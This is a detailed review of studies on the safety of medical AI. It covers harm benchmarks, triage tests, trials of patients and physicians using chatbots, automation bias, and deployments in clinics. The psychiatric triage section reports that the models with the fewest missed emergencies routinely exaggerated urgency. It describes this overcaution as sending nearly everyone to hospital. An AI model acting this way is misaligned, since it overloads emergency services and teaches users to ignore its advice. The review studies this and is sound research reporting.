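GPT-5.5 advised the doctor to cancel the next dose, speak to the patient's oncologist, and refer her urgently to an allergist. It said desensitisation should be attempted only where intensive care is available. The marking program found no errors in this advice. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended going ahead with the next infusion, more slowly and after protective drugs. The program matches each recommendation to the rated list. If all three doctors gave "proceed with the next infusion" a 1, recommending it is a severe error of commission. If they all gave "hold the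 next dose" a 9, failing to recommend it is a severe error of omission. One answer can contain both errors. The program is built on language models, but in a check against three physicians it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

For their main results, Wu and colleagues tested 20 general-purpose or medically trained models and four clinical AI tools with retrieval in May and June 2026. The share of cases in which a system gave advice with the potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Every system did worse on the variants, even though the added details should have made no difference, but the clinical tools' performance fell less than that of the others.

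More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This matters for anyone who hopes that a doctor will catch the mistakes. A wrong drug is there on the screen for the doctor to question, but a missing blood test leaves no trace, and an incomplete answer can read just as well as a complete one. (In a randomised study in the same paper, doctors who had an AI assistant also left out many good recommendations that it had made.)

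The rates may overstate the danger. The marking is strict, so an action that the advice implies but does not state can count as an omission. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect from a quick answer. Asking for a complete plan improved the general-purpose models' results but worsened those of the clinical tools. Wu and colleagues treat the rates as scores on this set of cases, not as the frequency of harm to patients. A good score also gives only limited reassurance. Results for variants of the same case were so strongly correlated that the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones, and most of the cases are outpatient puzzles rather than emergencies like that of the man with chest pain.

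### Compared with doing nothing

Wu and colleagues also scored a "do nothing" reference, an imaginary adviser who never recommends anything. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system they tested. They take this as a reminder that withholding AI can also harm patients, particularly where the wait for a specialist is long.

Doing better than no advice is a low bar, because these patients' own doctors had already decided that they needed specialist advice, and in reality they got it. The 37% figure also reflects how serious the cases were. In the other 63%, an adviser could have said nothing without making any error that all three doctors considered severe. The worst system had potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases, two-thirds of the 37% for no advice. The best system's rate was less than a tenth of that 37%.

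### Clinical tools against general-purpose models

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, where leading general-purpose models outscored OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two products widely used by clinicians. They later published the study in Nature Medicine. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the clinical tools just over 60%.

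One reviewer of the study's first version wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that its design and claims contained "fundamental flaws", but allowed that general-purpose models may well score highly on standard benchmarks. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reported on the controversy and found few independent evaluations of either kind of system and little data on whether these systems improve patients' outcomes.

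Both rankings could be right. Licensing questions test knowledge, while marks for a conversation depend partly on communication. A high NOHARM score requires a complete plan with nothing dangerous in it, which gives an obvious advantage to a tool that retrieves guidelines before it answers. How testers access a product also matters. When Wu and colleagues typed a subset of their cases into clinical products by hand, the products scored lower than the same systems had in automated testing wherever both results were available, though the test dates also differed. A hospital choosing a tool to suggest management plans should give NOHARM more weight than examination scores, because the NOHARM task is closer to the intended use.

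### When accuracy improves and safety does not

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate clinical AI is also safer, as buyers often assume. Their method, SaFE-Scale, used 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. They had a radiologist label every wrong option by the harm it could do. High-risk errors, a broader category than severe errors, are wrong answers that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them. The researchers ran 34 models that a hospital could host itself, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and other families, under six conditions.

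In the baseline condition, the models received only the question and its options. In two others they also received a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer, either alone or with one distracting sentence added. Two conditions used retrieval from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, either in a single step or through a program that searched and reasoned in several steps. These are the average results for five of the six conditions:

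| What the models received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk errors made with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Clinician's explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Single-step retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

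In the sixth condition, giving the models as much retrieved text as their input could hold raised accuracy only to 74.0% and took 50% longer.

Multi-step retrieval gave more right answers than single-step retrieval, but also more high-risk errors, and confident high-risk errors rose back to the level of models with no help. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose the system that made more of the dangerous mistakes. However, the differences are small for a test of 200 questions, and the paper's title somewhat overstates them. Across the whole table, high-risk errors make up between 40% and 47% of all wrong answers, so better evidence mostly reduced high-risk errors and wrong answers overall together. The results do establish that the kind of evidence a model receives matters a great deal. The choice of condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and model family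 only 8%.

Confidence was a poor warning of high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues measured it by asking a model the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and checking how consistently it chose the same option. Without outside evidence, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With multi-step retrieval, the averages were 96.8% and 93.0%. If a hospital showed doctors only answers with at least 80% confidence, two-thirds of the high-risk errors made without outside evidence would still reach them, as would more than three-quarters of those made with multi-step retrieval.

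Asking several models did not solve this either. When three models voted, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of the questions. The dangerous answers were also concentrated in a small number of questions. On the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models gave a high-risk answer without outside evidence. A developer could look for such questions and fix the answers one by one, but a user who asks one gets little protection from checking with another model.

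### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, drew wide attention in 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York reported in Nature Medicine that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. They wrote 60 short cases in pairs, one with measurements such as blood results and one with symptoms only. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to getting care, and whether the case included a remark that might sway the judgement. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

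Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, re-examined the released data and the original prompts. They point out that the 52% comes from just four vignettes, the only ones for which the emergency department was the single correct answer. Two describe an asthma attack, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood dangerously acidic. Each vignette had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. The prompt also told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

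In an early experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that requiring a model to answer with a letter could by itself make it fail to recommend emergency care. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 6 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

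That seemed to settle the matter, until they ran the 60 original vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original wording and a rewrite in the style of a patient's message, each with a forced letter and with a free answer:

| Wording and answer format | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged (four vignettes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
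| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

This time the models scored worse when they answered freely. The main reason seems to be that the scale has no option for "today". Asked about the diabetic patient without measurements, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also marked the free answers. They usually scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a missed emergency. All the under-triaged free answers on these four vignettes were scored that way. A clinician who reviewed two such answers considered them safe. The models may also have given somewhat different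 advice in each format, and the experiment cannot fully separate that from the effect of the marking.

The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Given the original prompts, six other models under-triaged in 17% of their answers on the same four vignettes. In a separate test on the same benchmark, OpenEvidence had an under-triage rate of 12.5%.

Part of the original finding held up in the replication. In every format, most answers to the asthma vignette without measurements recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. These answers may not be errors, because the clinician in the replication disagreed with the original verdict on this patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. ChatGPT Health also appears inconsistent in the released data. It sent the patient to the emergency department in the plain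 version of the vignette but recommended a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other 15. Each version has only one answer, so the exception could be luck. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI does not offer it in their region. Their results show that the alarming number is unreliable, but they do not establish that the product is safe.

### Psychiatric emergencies

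Benchmarks provide little evidence about how AI handles mental health. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a count by other researchers in which questions about suicide and self-harm made up less than 0.7% of the material. Mental health cases are also harder to triage, because there is seldom a blood test or heart tracing to go by.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, wrote 112 vignettes with the help of GPT-5.4. They cover conditions from depression and psychosis to eating disorders and confusion, with equal numbers at four levels of urgency. Another model turned each vignette into a message from the patient or a relative. In late March 2026 the researchers gave these messages to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Two of the researchers work for Microsoft,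 which makes a health chatbot of its own.)

The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 15.9%, because there were only 28 different emergency cases. In all 23, the model recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours rather than immediately. In their explanations, the models often identified that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer look after themselves, but rated the case as less urgent because the person was not actively suicidal or violent. People in that state may be in as much danger as someone who talks about suicide, but they look less like a typical psychiatric emergency.

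Of the models' 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case required. On cases that needed an assessment within a week, average accuracy was below 20%, and four models got none right. Clinicians also disagreed more about the middle levels of urgency, so some of these mismatches reflect real ambiguity. The models that missed the fewest emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases, so a low rate of missed emergencies can partly result from sending almost everyone to hospital. A benchmark that reported only the 5.5% would reward such overcaution, even though it fills emergency departments and may teach users to ignore the advice.

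The models' mistakes seem to come mainly from where they set the cut-offs between urgency levels. The models largely agreed on how to rank the cases by urgency. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs for each model, accuracy rose without an increase in missed emergencies. This is encouraging because a cut-off is easier to correct than a lack of medical understanding, but the researchers tested the adjustment only on reworded messages about the same cases.

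The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence. Stated confidence was high in 95.6% of the available ratings, although nearly half of the answers were wrong, and it was high for all 23 missed emergencies. The radiology test instead measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated the same answer. Both measures failed where a user would most need a warning, so a clinic could not rely on either to decide which patients a person should look at.

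### From the written case to the patient

Written cases are most useful when a system fails them. If a model recommends another infusion for the woman with melanoma even when it has all the relevant facts, there is no reason to expect better advice from a shorter message. Testers can find such a failure before it affects any patient.

A pass is harder to interpret, because whoever wrote the case has already supplied the relevant facts. The psychiatric messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision. A frightened person may type ten words and leave out a crucial fact. Earlier research that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite turned MedQA cases into step-by-step consultations in which the model had to gather the information. Diagnostic accuracy in some instances dropped to less than a tenth of the original. Models often try to fill the gaps. Of the free answers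 that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% contained a direct question to the patient, and 60% made the advice depend on something the patient would have to check or report. A test with only one message doesn't cover the patient's reply or what the model would do with it.

None of these tests involved patients who were ill, so none measured whether using a model improved or harmed anyone's health. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists comparisons in which leading models matched or outperformed clinicians on selected tasks. Most relied on simulated vignettes, and the supplement concludes that they do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

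Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which testers script the patient's replies in advance so that a model can ask questions before giving advice. Such a test would show whether a chatbot asks the man with chest pain if the ache spreads to his arm, but not whether he understands the question, answers it accurately, or goes to hospital when told to.

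## What happens when people use the answers

A chatbot can help the man with chest pain only if he describes his symptoms well enough and then acts sensibly on the reply. Some experiments therefore score what people decide after consulting a model, rather than the model's answers.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the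 conditions that could explain each case.

Participants imagined that a scenario was happening to them, chose one of the five options, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Bean and colleagues assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups had to consult a model at least once: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

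When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the participants who used a model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

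Participants fell further short of the models in naming conditions than in choosing an action, but a patient's safety depends more directly on the action. The gap in choosing an action is smaller partly because the models were not very good at it either. If every participant had copied the model's choice, more than four in ten would still have chosen wrongly.

### Where the right answer got lost

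The transcripts show that relevant conditions went missing at two points, first during the conversation and then between the conversation and the participant's final answer:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one, so more correct answers were lost after the right condition had appeared on the screen than before it appeared.

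The losses during the conversation occurred partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

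The advice also differed between people who described the same scenario in similar words. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in the scenario came from bleeding around the brain. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed. The difference was therefore not arbitrary, although Bean and colleagues present it as inconsistency. The model's mistake was to reassure the first participant without asking how the headache had started, as a doctor would have. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, likewise concludes that chatbots must get much better at asking for facts that patients don't realise are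 relevant.

After the conversation, participants had to decide which of the model's suggestions were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked suggestions at random. They had little basis for choosing, and one participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others noticed a mistake and led the model back to the right answer, so people without medical training can sometimes correct a model, but not reliably.

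Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which the participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as the patient in place of the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and they succeeded in different scenarios. These differences are a problem for the proposal to script patients' replies in advance.

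Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models in the trial are old. Current models give better answers and often ask for missing facts, which should reduce the losses during the conversation. It is less clear that this helps people recognise and follow good advice, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models will close the gap or widen it. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to act from a script. Someone who is really ill can answer questions that no script covers, but may be too frightened to think clearly. The 34.5% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the accuracy of people who use a chatbot in 2026. The trial does establish that a model's score on its own can be a very poor guide to how well people do with it.

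A later Chinese trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's completed *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, compares people using a language model with people using a search engine. The model is DeepSeek, according to the copy of the registry entry on the website Syfrah, and the plan includes comparisons with the model alone and with doctors. The trial's results bear directly on whether the Oxford finding holds for a different model in a different country. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises benchmarks for starting from cases that someone has already put into words, and calls what they miss the "preformulation gap". It tested models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with and without a short added instruction about directing people to care. It argues that developers should measure failures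 at first contact separately instead of inferring them from diagnostic accuracy. Because this was a demonstration with models, it does not replicate the Oxford trial.

### Doctors with an AI assistant

Doctors know which facts matter and can judge a model's suggestions, so less should be lost when they consult one. Early trials gave mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised study, although the model did well alone. In a later trial of patient care tasks, GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

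Wu and colleagues ran a larger study in April 2026 with a much newer model, using the 100 original cases from their NOHARM benchmark. They recruited 101 American physicians in general fields such as family medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions. Physicians could use the internet and medical reference works but no AI in the first condition, had a chat window with GPT-5.4 in the second, and could use anything they liked, including commercial clinical AI tools, in the third. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in their skill could not explain the results. The NOHARM marking program scored all 606 plans.

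Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the condition without it. Some physicians did not use the AI they had, and the gap was larger when plans were compared by whether AI was actually used, though this is weaker evidence because the physicians chose when to use it. These results are more encouraging than the Oxford trial's, but the physicians who had AI help still scored below many AI systems working alone.

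The physicians rarely discussed a case with the model at length. When they used the chat, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. They left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their final plans. If they had added every one of the model's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians' plans and the model's suggestions must therefore each have included things that the other missed.

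The comparison between doctors and machines is somewhat unfair to the doctors. Eight language models drafted the list of possible actions for each case before specialists rated them, so a good idea that a doctor had but none of those models did might earn no marks. The program's strict marking of implied actions also probably lowers a busy doctor's score more than a wordy model's. These problems weaken the claim that the models were better than the doctors, but they matter less for the finding that AI improved the doctors' plans, because the program marked all three conditions in the same way.

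### When the advice is wrong

GPT-5.4 was the best available model for this task, so Wu and colleagues' study provides little evidence about what doctors do with bad advice. The danger with such advice is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for this bias in a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

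Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the original ones scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the loss may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

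Other studies suggest that incorrect AI advice makes clinicians less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate in their diagnoses with incorrect AI recommendations than without help. Experience offers some protection. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not involve a language model, and a product that was wrong 30%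 of the time would be unlikely to reach a clinic.

Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to notice than those a model makes itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own errors. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering, and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer.

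The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and only one physician did worse overall. But their judgement of the citations strongly predicted whether they followed CORA, even when CORA was wrong. When a physician had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, the physician switched to CORA's answer in only 2 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported it, but in 15 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

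These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the misleading ones may have come with harder questions. Citations can still be useful. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Checking the sources is sensible, but a careful reader is most likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible source.

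### Trust and accuracy

People could protect themselves from bad answers if they trusted them less than good ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether they do. (The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025.) The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the model's answers for accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 members of the public rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them:

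| Source of the answer | Share of ratings that called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers gave the low-accuracy answers slightly lower ratings than the high-accuracy ones, but trusted them about as much as the doctors' answers. The differences in readers' willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. In another experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer, and were correct about half the time.

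GPT-3 is now an old model, and the comparison favoured it because some of the doctors' replies on HealthTap were terse or full of typing errors. The "low accuracy" answers also included some that the physicians considered doubtful rather than plainly wrong. A better model gives fewer bad answers, but it does not make readers any better at recognising the ones that remain, and smoother writing could make those harder to recognise.

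*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar pattern for newer models, though with only ten laypeople and five physicians. Both groups rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models on accuracy, urgency and potential harm, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. Laypeople did put more trust in those of Gemini's answers that physicians considered more accurate, but they found ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers harder to understand.

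In the Oxford trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, although they chose the right action no more often and were worse at naming conditions. They could not have known this, because nobody told them the right answers.

People report much less trust in AI when pollsters ask about it in general, as Gallup did. This may be partly because people respond to the label as well as the answer. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's than when they were labelled as an AI's. Physicians rated the model's answers about as highly as doctors' answers when they did not know the source, and significantly lower when they did. Someone can therefore distrust medical chatbots in general and still believe a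 particular reply. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may lower trust in good and bad answers alike, without helping readers tell them apart.

### Whether a human check is a safeguard

Hospitals and companies often respond to worries about errors by promising that a human will check the output. The Oxford trial is evidence against relying on members of the public to do this, because they usually lack the knowledge. The evidence for clinicians is more favourable, but they did not catch errors reliably in any of these experiments.

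Chanda and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often physicians catch a system's errors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians still gave the right final answer in 31 of those, or about a third. If a system makes a severe error in one answer out of 1,000 and its checkers catch a third of these errors, patients still face a severe error in one answer out of 1,500. To bring the rate down to one in 10,000, the checkers would have to catch nine out of ten. Clinicians may be better at catching severe errors than wrong answers to dermatology questions, but a hospital would need to measure this before relying on it.

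The same figures support a stronger objection, that checking can make results worse. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have done about five points better by copying its answers. They corrected 31 of CORA's mistakes but gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for chest X-rays, where radiologists with AI did no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. If this pattern is general, requiring a human check would leave some patients with a wrong diagnosis when the AI's was right.

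Lower average accuracy is a serious objection to a check, but that measure counts all errors equally. A check that rejects several harmless suggestions and stops one fatal drug dose may still be worth having, even though it lowers the average. The decision to use a check should therefore depend on which errors it catches and which it adds, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions cannot show that.

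A check can also be designed to preserve more of the model's good suggestions. In Wu and colleagues' study, most of the value that physicians lost came from leaving such suggestions out. A useful rule might be for physicians to write their own plan first, then go through the model's suggestions one by one and give a reason for each one they reject. Comparing their plan with the model's answer should also make omissions easier to notice. No trial described here has tested this rule, and it would take time that many doctors do not have.

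Another option, which has some experimental support, is to direct the checker's attention to the doubtful answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

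The benefit is real, but its size is uncertain, and the trial probably shows the method at its best. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher inserted on purpose, but they are less likely to detect one that they would make themselves. In the radiology tests, three models sometimes agreed on the same wrong option. A green light could then appear beside a dangerous recommendation and make a doctor less likely to question it. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies review one another's work better than models from a single company do, which suggests that some of their errors differ. They also found that a badly chosen team can do worse than its best member.

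A hospital that wants to count a human check as a safeguard can test it as these trials did. In training or simulation, it can insert known severe errors, including omissions, into the outputs staff review, and record how many they catch under normal time pressure. It should also count how often they reject good advice. The test has to continue after the system is in use, because staff who have seen hundreds of correct answers may check the next one less carefully. A doctor's signature on each output shows who approved it and may settle who is liable, but it does not show that the doctor would have noticed a mistake.

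All these experiments also leave out the best reason for involving a clinician, which is that the clinician can see the patient. The doctors and the models worked from the same written cases, so the doctors had no extra information about the patient. A nurse who sees that a man with chest pain is grey and sweating can overrule a model's reply about muscle strain, even if the model answers medical questions better than the nurse does.

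## Evidence from clinics and reports of harm

Studies in working clinics involve real patients, whom clinicians can examine and researchers can follow up. Few such studies of language models exist so far, and nearly all of them put a clinician between the model and the patient.

### A chatbot that interviews patients before their appointment

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language model set up to hold medical conversations. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it with 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic who had urgent care appointments within the next five days. AMIE asked about their symptoms in a text chat, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary beforehand.

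A supervising doctor watched every chat with AMIE live on a shared screen. The doctor had to stop the chat if the patient might harm themselves or someone else, became badly distressed by it, or asked to stop, or if it could lead to clinical harm. The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, though by the rule of three the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. They did make remarks to three patients. One clarified symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. Someone chatting alone at home would not have had this help. The supervisor also spoke to every patient afterwards and corrected any errors, so the study cannot show what patients would have done after an unsupervised chat.

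Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended their appointments and agreed on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases. It was among the first three suggestions in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with the clinicians', without knowing whose they were. They rated the overall quality as similar and found no significant difference in safety, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

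This comparison is not fully independent. Most of the clinicians who answered a survey had read AMIE's suggestions before they saw the patient. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis that doctors graded it against. The clinicians could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not do. AMIE's management plans went into a research file that neither patients nor clinicians saw, so the finding about the plans' safety is also based on judging written answers.

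A feasibility study tests whether people can use a system in practice without obvious danger. This one had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better or worse with AMIE than without it. The patients were also narrowly selected: clinic staff had already identified those who needed emergency care, and the study excluded known pregnancies, mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. Even so, two patients' chats revealed a concern about pregnancy or mental health that did not match the recorded reason for their visit. A system's operating profile is hard to control even with this much screening.

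Randomised studies of similar chatbots have begun to appear. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested one that patients use before seeing a specialist. According to Brodeur and colleagues, it made consultations more efficient and made care seem better coordinated. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares two structured chatbots with a minimally instructed one. It examines how well patients prepare for an appointment, not whether they recover.

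### An AI checker in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians had to open an earlier version of the tool themselves and did so in only about 60% of visits.

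The new version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a part of the record, such as symptoms, diagnosis or medicines. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell signalled a moderate concern, which the clinician could read or ignore. A red alert, for instance about missing vital signs, opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could still reject the advice.

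In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study compared about 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians marked the notes of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

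UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that the unusually high baseline error rate and a non-standard way of counting diagnostic errors may have inflated the improvement. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

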